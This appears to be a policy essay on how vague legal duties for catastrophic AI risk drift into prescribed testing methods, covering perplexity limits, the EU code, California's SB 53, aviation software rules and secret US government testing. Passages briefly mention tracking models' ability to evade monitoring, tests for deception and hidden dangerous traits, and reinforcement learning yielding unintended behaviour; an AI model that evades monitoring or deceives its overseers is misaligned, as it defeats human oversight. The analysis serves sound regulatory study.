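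Comparing models from different companies is harder. Cotra and colleagues note that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so a competitor could not run the same test unless OpenAI shared that text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores vary with how a model divides text into tokens. The model in the example above gave the passage a probability of 1/64. If another model gave it the same probability but divided it into three tokens, its log-perplexity would be ln 64 / 3, or about 1.39 instead of 1.04, although it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would have to agree to do so and to use the same text.

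Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback to solve problems and write code.

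The figures he used are in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz similarly observes that OpenAI's own data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

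Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, without making the model any weaker. Companies usually have a reason to inflate their test scores, but here a company would want to score badly to stay within the limit. This is easier because *perplexity* depends on whether a model has the right amount of confidence as well as on whether it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always get the better perplexity score, because a more confident model has to be correspondingly more accurate to score better.

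Suppose that a model chooses between two possible tokens, is right nine times in ten, and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9. Its log-perplexity is

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Now suppose that its developer changes a setting so that it gives the same choices a probability of 0.999. It is still right nine times in ten, but its log-perplexity is

−(0.9 × ln 0.999 + 0.1 × ln 0.001) ≈ 0.69

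The loss has more than doubled, and the developer can change the setting back after the test. A rule could prevent this trick by requiring testers to adjust each model's confidence to its best setting before they measure the loss. It would then need further instructions for the next trick, and a rule that started as a single number would gradually come to include a detailed test procedure.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit meant to improve safety would push companies towards a riskier way of building models.

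Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all four measures at once. But someone would have to choose the tests behind the capability index and decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange.

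Competition helps explain why OpenAI wanted a shared number, which law and a shortage of good tests do not fully explain. A company that agrees to hold back wants to know that its competitors are holding back too, and this is much easier if they all report the same measure. OpenAI's leaders argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. Companies would have this reason to name a test, even one with known faults, if there were no regulator.

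Government still has some role. Mowshowitz quotes Altman linking the proposal to a White House accord in which the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices. If they settled on perplexity, it would probably become one of the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 requires large developers to address in their frameworks. The measure would then have some legal weight in California, even though no legislator had chosen it.

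## Why the cases drift, and where they differ

The cases differ most in who chooses the method and in what a company must do to use another one.

| Case | Duty as written | Who specifies the method | Alternatives allowed? | Has anyone used one? | Time to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" | An industry committee, whose standard the FAA recognises | Yes, with proof of equivalence | In part: Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs | 19 years between the last two versions |
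| EU AI Act and code | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; evaluate models with standardised protocols | The developer, within the code and the AI Office's reading of it | Yes for listed tests; no substitute for open-ended testing | Meta declined to sign the code; no published case of a signatory replacing a listed test | A review at least every two years; guidance at any time |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care | The developer, subject to audit rules and a court's later judgment | Yes | Never in force | Yearly state guidance |
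| SB 53 (RAISE Act nearly identical) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | Yes, without approval | There is no official method to depart from | Whenever the company likes, with notice of material changes |
| Texas's defence | Avoid certain prohibited uses of AI | NIST or another recognised body | Yes, within the framework or without the defence | Not known | Whenever that body updates its framework |
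| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | Licensed verifiers, above a federal minimum | Yes, if the verifier accepts it | Not in force | Whenever officials approve a change |
| Developers' own policies | Keep to thresholds the company set itself | The developer | Yes | Yes: OpenAI retired two saturated tests | As little as 19 days |

The column on whether anyone has used an alternative is the weakest part of the table. Aviation is the only case where a company has clearly replaced part of an official method, so the burden of departing from the usual method under the AI laws is mostly inferred from their texts.

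### The argument in five steps

The argument that outcome rules for catastrophic risk will drift runs as follows:

1. Nobody can directly observe the probability of a rare catastrophe.
2. A company with a duty to keep that probability low has to convince someone that it has done so, and needs evidence.
3. The evidence has to come from a procedure that other people can inspect, such as a test, a review or a calculation.
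4. Companies, officials, auditors and courts all gain from agreeing on the procedure in advance.
5. Once they agree, they come to expect that procedure, and a company that uses another has to justify itself.

The difficulty of observing the harm is nearly unavoidable, at least until researchers find a dependable way to calculate the risk, but it doesn't apply to common harms such as data leaks. The need for evidence depends on the law. It is mostly absent under SB 53, which doesn't require a company to prove that its model is safe. If a law does require proof, the proof must come from some procedure, since even an expert's opinion is weak evidence unless the expert has examined something.

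The argument so far shows that every company needs some procedure, but not that they all need the same one. Five developers could submit five different kinds of study, and an official with enough time and expertise could judge each on its merits. The last two steps are needed to explain why rules drift toward requiring particular methods, and they depend on institutions: who bears the consequences of a delay, how many staff the regulator has, and what a court will accept. Research on other kinds of regulation is most useful for these two steps.

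### How a vague duty acquires a specific meaning

Lawyers often distinguish rules, which are precise instructions such as a speed limit, from standards, which are vague ones such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that the two grow more alike in use. People who apply a standard in case after case make it more precise by developing tests and following earlier decisions, while people who apply a rule loosen it by making exceptions when it gives a silly result. His follow-up, *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), calls the narrowing of standards "rulification" and connects it with the burden of having too many options.

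This explains part of what happened in aviation. "Extremely improbable" was a standard, and officials made it more like a rule by attaching a figure of one in a billion. But the figure still describes an outcome. Regulators turned to a software process because nobody could test whether software met the figure, and a preference for precision alone would not have led them to do so. Schauer's argument fits SB 1047's "reasonable care" better, since a court would have had to work out what the words required.

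Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes how this narrowing happens within one system. The main example is the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, which was trying to rely more on broad principles such as treating customers fairly. Black finds seven paradoxes in this approach:

- **Interpretation.** A principle in general words can acquire a very specific meaning.
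- **Communication.** Plain language makes the aim clearer to managers, but lawyers and regulators may read it differently.
- **Compliance.** Firms may choose their own methods, yet often behave cautiously and alike.
- **Enforcement.** Principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much of it turns them into detailed rules.
- **Internal management.** Compliance staff gain more scope for judgement, which can overload them.
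- **Ethics.** Firms have more reason to ask what is right, but also to calculate whether a breach is worth the risk.
- **Trust.** Principles can build trust between regulator and firm, but work only where some trust already exists.

The interpretive paradox can arise without any change to a rule's text. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not state what proportion of a company's shares the public must be able to buy, but the exchange had a rule of thumb of at least 10%, and advisers in that market knew it. Someone who read only the rules would have thought companies had more freedom than they did.

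Detail can also move from a regulator's rulebook into guidance written by another body. The FSA cut its money laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group. Under a related scheme, it could confirm that it accepted particular industry guidance. A firm that followed this guidance could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, and the FSA promised not to use it as a "sword" against firms that didn't. Firms were formally free to use their own methods, but those that did lacked the shield, which is the same unequal treatment that a safe harbour creates.

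Black calls the danger that a regulator will reject a firm's reading of a principle "interpretive risk". Traders at Citigroup, for example, sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought some back at lower prices. They had broken no specific rule, but the FSA fined the bank £4 million and took £9.96 million in profits for breaching two broad principles. The principles let the FSA punish trades that nobody writing detailed rules had foreseen, but the case also gave every other bank a reason to ask exactly what the principles required. Black expects that if a regulator punishes every infraction, firms will demand detailed rules and the principles-based approach "will not survive".

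If that is right, the EU's code may become more prescriptive when the Commission starts to fine developers, even if the Commission would prefer not to change it. Black's account is limited evidence, because there was no detailed research at the time on how firms had put the fairness principle into practice, and part of the case for convergence is anecdotal. The financial crisis then changed the politics of the subject, and two years later Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, asked what future the approach had.

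### Why developers follow guidance that doesn't bind them

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) has the best evidence on companies' motives. Critics had long accused American agencies of using guidance to impose rules without the public consultation that binding regulations require. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in 2016 and 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. About a quarter were career officials, nearly half worked in or for industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, including drugs, the environment, aviation and banking.

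Parrillo reached three conclusions. Companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, and agencies are sometimes inflexible about it. The pressure is not universal, however, and features of each regulatory system predict where it will be strong. And it seldom comes from officials acting in bad faith. Four features matter most:

- The company needs approval before it can sell a product or receive a benefit.
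- The agency monitors the company continuously, so the company wants to stay on good terms with it.
- The company employs compliance staff whose training and careers favour following guidance.
- Enforcement is likely or expensive, even for a company that might win.

Drug approval is an extreme case of the first of these. A former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Parrillo that when an applicant asks to depart from guidance, the agency often replies, "you can, but it will be a review issue". The applicant must spend heavily on a study before learning whether the FDA will accept it. Another former official recommended finding out what the FDA wants and doing it without argument.

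A regulator's power to delay approval can matter as much as its power to refuse it. Carmakers can't ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies its emissions, so they do what the responsible office asks. A paper mill renewing its permit can keep operating under the old one while it waits, as long as it applied on time and in good faith. According to a former senior official at the agency, mills push back harder than carmakers.

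Workplace safety is the counterexample. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) doesn't approve workplaces in advance, and where it enforces the law itself, it has so few inspectors that an average employer might see one about once a century. Its fines are often a few thousand dollars. A former OSHA official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Large companies with safety departments were more attentive, though some of their experts thought they knew more than OSHA did.

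Parrillo found interviewees by asking each one to name others who knew the subject, so the study can't show how often companies across the economy follow guidance. It is much better at showing why they do, and the contrast with OSHA makes the explanation more convincing than complaints from the drug industry alone would.

The same features help explain the differences between the cases in the table. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval, deals with the FAA for decades and loses money if an unusual proposal delays certification. It would have a strong motive to follow DO-178C even if it thought another method was better. A developer under the EU code faces a regulator that can impose large fines and has regular access to its reports, but it can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its tests. In that respect it is closer to the paper mill than to the carmaker. SB 53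 resembles OSHA's regime because it requires no approval and its penalties are small. But OSHA's guidance is easy to ignore partly because millions of workplaces escape notice, while a frontier developer has too few competitors to go unnoticed.

### Why regulators and auditors prefer a familiar method

An official who makes an exception for one company may have to explain it to all the others. Parrillo's interviewees described competitors who complained of unfair treatment, campaigners and politicians who suspected favouritism, and agencies that feared a flood of similar requests. Refusing an unusual proposal is also less work than evaluating it, which takes staff time and often requires a senior official's approval. These motives are mostly respectable, since a regulator that treated similar cases differently would deserve criticism.

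Guidance also helps an agency's leaders control their own staff. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, which compares three American agencies including OSHA, points out that guidance must bind staff to some extent to serve this purpose. Companies usually deal with those staff, so guidance that formally binds only the staff can still determine what a company has to produce.

The AI Office's plan to score external evaluators reflects these motives, because a score would let a small staff treat developers alike and defend its decisions.

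Auditors prefer methods that another auditor can repeat, especially where an official could order a second assessment, as under the FRONTIER Act. Auditors and consultants also carry methods from client to client. Black describes how consultants sold British financial firms systems for complying with the fairness principle that differed in detail but shared the same fundamentals. A verifier that worked for three AI developers would probably spread methods in the same way, without Congress requiring it.

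### Why courts may accept the usual method as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a theory of how companies' own practices become the legal test of their conduct. She called it legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. In her account, a legislature passes an ambiguous law, and companies respond with visible structures such as policies and complaint procedures. These spread until people associate them with compliance. Lawyers then cite them in court, and judges come to treat them as evidence that a company obeyed the law.

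Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring only when the judge treated a structure as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, without seriously examining whether the structure worked. The statutes did not require any of these structures, but deference in the district courts rose from 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

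Judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent. This finding applies most directly to AI, because the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be observed either.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. Other things being equal, each structure to which a judge deferred was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four. The fall was about 70% for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate, so employers did almost as well when the judge deferred without examining the structure.

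In one case, an employee had to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't show whether deference caused such results or merely justified decisions judges had already made. They doubt it was mostly a pretext, partly because the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more.

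Under SB 1047, a judge could similarly have checked whether a developer had run the same studies as its competitors without checking whether those studies were any good, although the bill also made the protocol's quality a factor. California's suit against OpenAI may test this in practice, since the company has cited its safeguards and detailed reports in its defence.

The analogy is imperfect, however, because thousands of discrimination suits give a habit time to form, while courts may see very few suits over catastrophic AI risk. Krieger and colleagues also cite evidence that some workplace structures work: affirmative action plans with goals and timetables reduced inequality, while many diversity programmes did little. A review of Edelman's later book, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), raises the questions of under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective and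 why only some become established. These questions are still open for AI tests.

### Weak points in the argument

Several of the duties in the table were never pure outcome rules. SB 53 is a management rule. Article 55 requires developers to attack their own models, so a developer that does this is following a method rule, and there has been no drift. A legislature or regulator may also openly add a method after learning that it works, as Schuett and colleagues recommended. That is a planned change, and counting every such addition as drift would make the argument true by definition.

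Treating processes as tests also makes the argument look stronger than it is. DO-178C prescribes a particular coverage criterion, and an engineer can state exactly what satisfies it. Most of the AI documents are much less specific, calling for capability thresholds, external evaluators or a risk management framework, each of which leaves room for many different studies. There is fairly good evidence of convergence on these processes, but little evidence that any AI law has caused developers to converge on a named benchmark. Anthropic's manipulation result is about the closest example among the cases.

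Selection is also a problem. Aviation is a famous example of a process standard standing in for a failure rate, so anyone looking for drift would choose it, and finding drift there doesn't show how common drift is. It can still show how drift happens. To estimate its frequency, a researcher would have to list outcome rules for rare harms before knowing how they turned out, then count how many drifted. Parrillo's study comes closer to this because it includes agencies with guidance that companies ignore. New Zealand's leaky buildings also show that a method doesn't always fill the gap left by an outcome rule, since builders there went ahead without one.

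Schauer's own argument raises a harder problem, because he thought rules also become more like standards. In *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, a lecture for international prosecutors, Schauer (2005) observed that people value both rules and discretion, though the two are in tension. The cases include some changes in this direction. Certifiers let Airbus use proofs where the usual process called for tests. The EU's drafters removed performance indicators from the code, and California's legislators replaced "sufficient" tests with "a testing procedure". The EU and California examples are weaker support for Schauer, because there people under political pressure changed the text, while his argument concerns how people apply a law once they have it.

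If both pulls are real, an outcome rule should usually end up somewhere in the middle, where officials expect one method but a company has some way to use another. That describes aviation well. But without a way to predict which pull will be stronger, a theory of convergence could explain almost any result.

For catastrophic risk, the pressure to fix methods is probably stronger than the pressure to relax them. Officials make exceptions to a rule when they can see that it has produced a bad result, such as a speed limit delaying an ambulance. But if a required AI test misses a danger, or a rejected test would have caught it, nobody may find out until there is a disaster. Developers will still complain, sometimes rightly, that a test is slow or expensive. Officials will have no accident record to help them tell a wasteful test from a merely inconvenient one, so they will usually find it safer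 to keep the test.

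## Ways to keep the choice of method open

A legislature that wants developers to be free to use better methods has to write that freedom into the law. People have proposed several ways to do this. One is to let rules become more specific but try to control when that happens.

### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues would begin regulation with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how developers met the duty, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerged and officials gained expertise, lawmakers would turn more of the principles into rules.

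Their reasons are mostly about what legislatures and developers know. In 2024, when they wrote, testing for dangerous capabilities was "more art than science", so any test a legislature wrote into law could soon be obsolete. In a survey they cite, 98% of 51 specialists agreed that leading laboratories should run such tests, but that agreement doesn't settle which tests the law should require. Developers employ many of the best safety researchers and can give them full access to models. A fixed rule would give companies less reason to pay for better methods. But companies also have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety, so the proposal combines freedom to choose methods with close supervision.

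Four questions set the limit on how specific a requirement should be:

1. How well do people understand the risk?
2. Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
3. How much does legal certainty matter?
4. How closely do companies' incentives match the purpose of the rule?

Regulators can write a specific rule for a well-understood risk with a known remedy. Where companies' interests diverge from the public's, regulators need either specific rules or close oversight. Who should write the details depends on which body has the expertise, how quickly it can update its text, whether its interests match the public's, and whether a higher body can supervise it. For instance, a regulator should hesitate to permanently hand important details to a standards body that industry dominates.

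How specific a rule can be depends on the requirement. Schuett and colleagues thought lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report. For testing, the broadest rule they describe would require only "adequate methods". A slightly narrower one would mention evaluations and red-teaming and explain their purpose.

The proposal depends heavily on the assumption that officials can judge a developer's method more easily than they can write one. This is true of many engineering problems but less clearly true of a test for deception, because an official who doesn't know how to detect deception in a model may not know whether the developer's test detects it.

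Lawmakers would also need a way to remove a requirement to use a particular method. Schuett and colleagues recount that American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. A required test is easier to remove if an agency openly decided to require it than if the requirement developed gradually, because critics know whom to ask to withdraw it.

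### Equivalence clauses with a procedure and a deadline

The EU code's recital on alternative means falls short of a full equivalence clause, and aviation's version leaves the applicant to work out what would prove that another method is at least as good. A stronger clause would state what the applicant must prove, who decides and how long they have.

The rule should say what happens if the office misses the deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed office will eventually approve a poor test. If silence counts as refusal, officials can ignore the deadline without consequences for themselves. As a compromise, the developer could use the new method alongside the old one until the office decides. The developer would have to pay for both, but the office could compare them directly.

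Even with a comparison, equivalence is hard to prove. Suppose that researchers train 20 models to have a hidden dangerous trait and run both tests on each. The established test catches 14 and the new one catches 17. Thirteen of these are the same models, so the new test alone catches four and the old test alone catches one. If the two tests were equally good, each of the five disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least four favouring the new test would be

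(5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 19%

The result is encouraging but far from proof. To reach the usual 5% standard with five disagreements, the new test would have to do better in all of them. A clause that required only a method "no worse" than the old one would have to specify how much worse was still acceptable, and few officials would want to approve that number. If the clause doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, an official can always ask for more.

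An equivalence clause also means that new methods are still judged against the established test. A new method may get little credit for finding dangers that the old test was not designed to find. Once approved, the alternatives can become a second list of accepted methods, as happened with aviation's supplement on formal methods. Publishing each decision with its reasons would help, especially for smaller companies, which could rely on evidence that a larger one had paid for.

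### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, perhaps that releasing a model won't make serious cyberattacks unacceptably likely. The developer supports this with smaller claims, for example that the model can't break into well-defended systems without expert help and that its safeguards would stop most people who tried to misuse it. The developer chooses the evidence for each claim, so a competitor could defend the same main claim quite differently.

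Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a safety case before a developer releases a new frontier system. The EU's Model Report already resembles one, because developers have to justify the release in it. Under aviation's Overarching Properties, applicants were likewise asked to argue that their system had a few broad qualities.

Reviewing these arguments is hard. If a safety case depends on five claims all being true, and an official is 95% confident in each, the official's confidence in the whole case could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% chances of error may add up. To guarantee at least 99% confidence in the whole, the official would need 99.8% confidence in each claim, which few capability tests can support.

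Safety cases could turn into requirements to use particular methods if officials and developers adopted a template to save time. A template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability would have a space for test results, and developers would soon learn which results officials accept. After a few approvals, a company that submitted something else would have to explain itself, even though the law would still require only a sound argument.

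Without a template, however, a company can write a bad safety argument, as the Nimrod review found. An official could hire independent reviewers to challenge each argument, but they would need expertise that is scarce outside the companies.

### Criteria for good evidence

A regulator can also state what makes evidence good without naming a test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed four criteria for evaluations under the EU's AI Act: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU code later used the first three.

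Familiar kinds of test can lack validity. Rewording a benchmark's questions can change a model's score substantially, which suggests that the score partly measures the wording. One researcher ran the same benchmark ten times in the same way and got noisy results. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content, but users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further, so the results were a poor guide to the real risk. These tests would have satisfied a rule that merely required a benchmark, while a rule based on validity could exclude them and allow a sound method that nobody had used before.

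The criteria do favour some methods. An automated benchmark is easier to repeat than a week of probing by three biologists. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility won't suit every kind of evaluation, but they want its absence "carefully justified", and mainly expert red-teamers would have to provide that justification.

*Portability*, which the code left out, means different organisations can run an evaluation on their own systems without much extra engineering. Paskov and colleagues want software that makes evaluations almost "plug and play". This would help small companies most, since they could run tests they couldn't afford to build. Portability might also narrow the choice of method more than any other criterion, because a developer with a release deadline will tend to run whatever tests the software already includes.

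Paskov and colleagues foresaw some of this and warned that rigid standards could do harm. They proposed a taskforce of independent researchers, within the bodies that the AI Act set up, to keep the standards current. Developers would ask the taskforce which tests meet its criteria. If it answered with a list, most of them would care more about the list than the criteria.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

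EU officials must review their code every two years, but they can leave it unchanged. An expiry date would shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep a named evaluation, because the evaluation would lose its official status on a set day unless someone showed that it still worked.

Tests for AI models go out of date. Paskov and colleagues note that a benchmark becomes less reliable as its questions leak into training data, and models can also outgrow a test, as with the two that OpenAI retired. A fixed expiry date deals poorly with either problem, since a test can become useless in months. Officials could instead let a test lapse when the leading models all score above, say, 95%. But if every model scores highly on a test of dangerous capabilities, the models themselves may be dangerous, so developers should still have to study the danger after the test lapses.

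Routine renewal is the obvious way for this design to fail. When a test is about to expire and nobody has a replacement ready, an official will find it easier to extend the old test than to defend having no test. Neither the EU code nor the California and New York laws put expiry dates on particular tests, so they provide no evidence of how often this would happen.

### Liability without a safe harbour

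In theory, strict liability can avoid the question of methods, because a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Take again a company with a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. Its expected liability is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year. A method that cut the chance to 1.5% would lower this to $7.5 million, whether or not regulators knew about the method.

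A duty of reasonable care is less neutral between methods, even without a safe harbour, because a court would probably compare the developer with its competitors, as under SB 1047.

Strict liability works less well as the possible harm grows. If a disaster does $100 billion of damage and the developer has only $20 billion, it can pay at most a fifth of the loss. A safeguard that would limit the damage to $50 billion would still leave the developer owing everything it has, so liability gives it no reason to add one. Lawmakers could make developers buy insurance, but insurers' checklists could then require particular methods again.

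### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets*, the model that the American verifier bills partly follow. A government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire a private regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the required results.

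This works best if the government can see the results. An early version of the proposal used attacks on AI models in commercial drones as its example, and a crashed drone is easy to count. Catastrophes are another matter. Suppose that two private regulators each oversee five developers for ten years, which makes 50 developer-years each. Under the lax one, every developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and under the strict one the chance is 0.1%. The probability that nothing goes wrong is

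Lax: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

Strict: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

After ten years, the lax regulator would more likely than not have a perfect record, even though its clients were ten times as dangerous. The government would then have to judge the private regulators by their methods, which is the problem it hired them to solve.

### Secret government testing in the United States

A government could also run the tests itself. Developers could then evaluate their models however they liked, because officials would rely on their own results. The United States has started running its own tests of cyber capabilities, mostly in secret.

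Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The process measures models' cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

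The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme without authority from a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one.

Events soon made the word "voluntary" doubtful. Adam Conner describes them in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner (2026) used the same label in *The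 Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare. From the other side of American politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as de facto involuntary preapproval.

OpenAI could have refused, and the export controls applied to only one company. But any developer that had watched a competitor lose its newest products would think carefully before turning down a request. In practice, frontier developers now need something like the advance approval that companies in Parrillo's study needed, which made those companies so compliant.

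The public knows very little about what the government wants. When the White House announced in August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, partly on the ground that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security" (Bot Mutiny, 2026,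 *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

### Whether secrecy prevents drift

There are good reasons to keep a test secret. Developers can't train a model to pass questions they haven't seen, and they can't turn the test into an industry standard by copying it into their safety policies. Publishing a detailed hacking test might also help attackers. If the test is secret, officials can replace it when it gets old without consulting anyone. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that agencies must "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, presumably to keep pace with new models.

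The NSA's benchmarking process is itself a method, and developers have no obvious way to offer a better one, because they can't compare their own tests with one they haven't seen. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate", has no deadline for responding, and gives participating developers little chance to challenge a decision that their model is covered. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warns that the arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Companies have good reason to guess what the NSA measures and run similar tests before they submit a model. Outsiders will have no way of knowing if those guesses converge.

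Some companies also have to guess less than others. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. AEI, a free-market think tank, prefers standards that practitioners develop from experience, because it fears that government licensing would protect established companies from new ones. That fear looks reasonable here, although practitioners' standards can also spread by copying, as METR's template did.

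Much of the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding the test questions. The government could keep those private and still publish which abilities it measures, roughly where the threshold lies, how a developer can dispute a result, and what evidence it has that the scores predict real attacks. Cooley contrasts the American process with the EU's publicly available criteria for classifying AI. A published threshold might tempt a developer to hold a model's score just below it. But if the government publishes no rules, outsiders can't tell whether the test is out of date or whether every developer is now building models around it, and secrecy is more likely to hide these problems than to prevent them.

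### Open tools in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but the government set it up as a research body rather than a regulator, and it shares much more of its work. Its software, Inspect, lets anyone run and score evaluations in a range of areas.

Open tools can still lead to drift, since developers may prefer tests that are easy to run in Inspect. But critics can examine those tests and show where they fail, and a researcher with a better test can build it in the same software. The institute's openness leaves it with less leverage over developers. It had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the American order asks developers for up to 30 days, backed by the possibility of export controls.

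### What the designs cost and which can work together

Every design has to be paid for in some mixture of expert staff, uncertainty for companies and expense for small firms. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Design | Expertise the regulator needs | Legal certainty for developers | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles first, rules later | High from the start, for supervision | Low at first, then higher | Low if only frontier developers are covered |
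| Equivalence clause | High for each application | High for the usual test, lower for others | High for the first applicant, lower for later ones if decisions are public |
| Safety cases | Very high, because each argument differs | Low until officials have decided several cases | High, because each firm writes a full argument |
| Evidence criteria | Fairly high, in statistics and in each field of risk | Moderate | Moderate, and lower with shared software |
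| Expiry dates | Moderate, mostly near each date | Falls as the date approaches | Repeated cost of adopting new tests |
| Strict liability | Low for regulators, higher for courts | Clear about who pays, unclear about how much | One large claim could bankrupt a firm |
| Regulatory markets | High, to supervise the private regulators | Depends on the private regulator | Fees, though firms can shop around |
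| Secret government testing | Very high | Very low | Little testing cost, but little idea what to expect |

Schuett and colleagues thought the leading developers could cope with legal uncertainty because those companies were few and rich. They recommended lighter rules for everyone else. The low marks for certainty are therefore easier to accept for frontier developers than for a start-up.

Several of the designs work well together. Officials can use criteria for good evidence to decide whether two tests are equivalent, and the same criteria would help reviewers judge the evidence in a safety case. An expiry date gives developers a regular occasion to propose a replacement. Strict liability can be combined with any of these, as long as following an approved method is no defence in court.

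Secret tests fit badly with an equivalence clause, because an applicant would have to match something it can't see. A regulatory market needs private regulators to use different methods, so a detailed official list of methods would defeat its purpose. Staffing also limits these designs, since nearly all of them need the same few specialists, many of whom work for the developers. A small office could probably publish criteria and decide a handful of equivalence applications each year, but it would struggle to examine a full safety case for every new model.

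## Whether informal prescription locks methods in

Keeping the choice of method open takes money and scarce experts, so it matters how much harm drift does. A method can be common because it is good, and one that is expensive to leave harms no one as long as nothing better exists. The harm comes from *lock-in*, which occurs when an old method persists because switching to a better one costs too much. Drift makes lock-in more likely but doesn't prove that it has happened.

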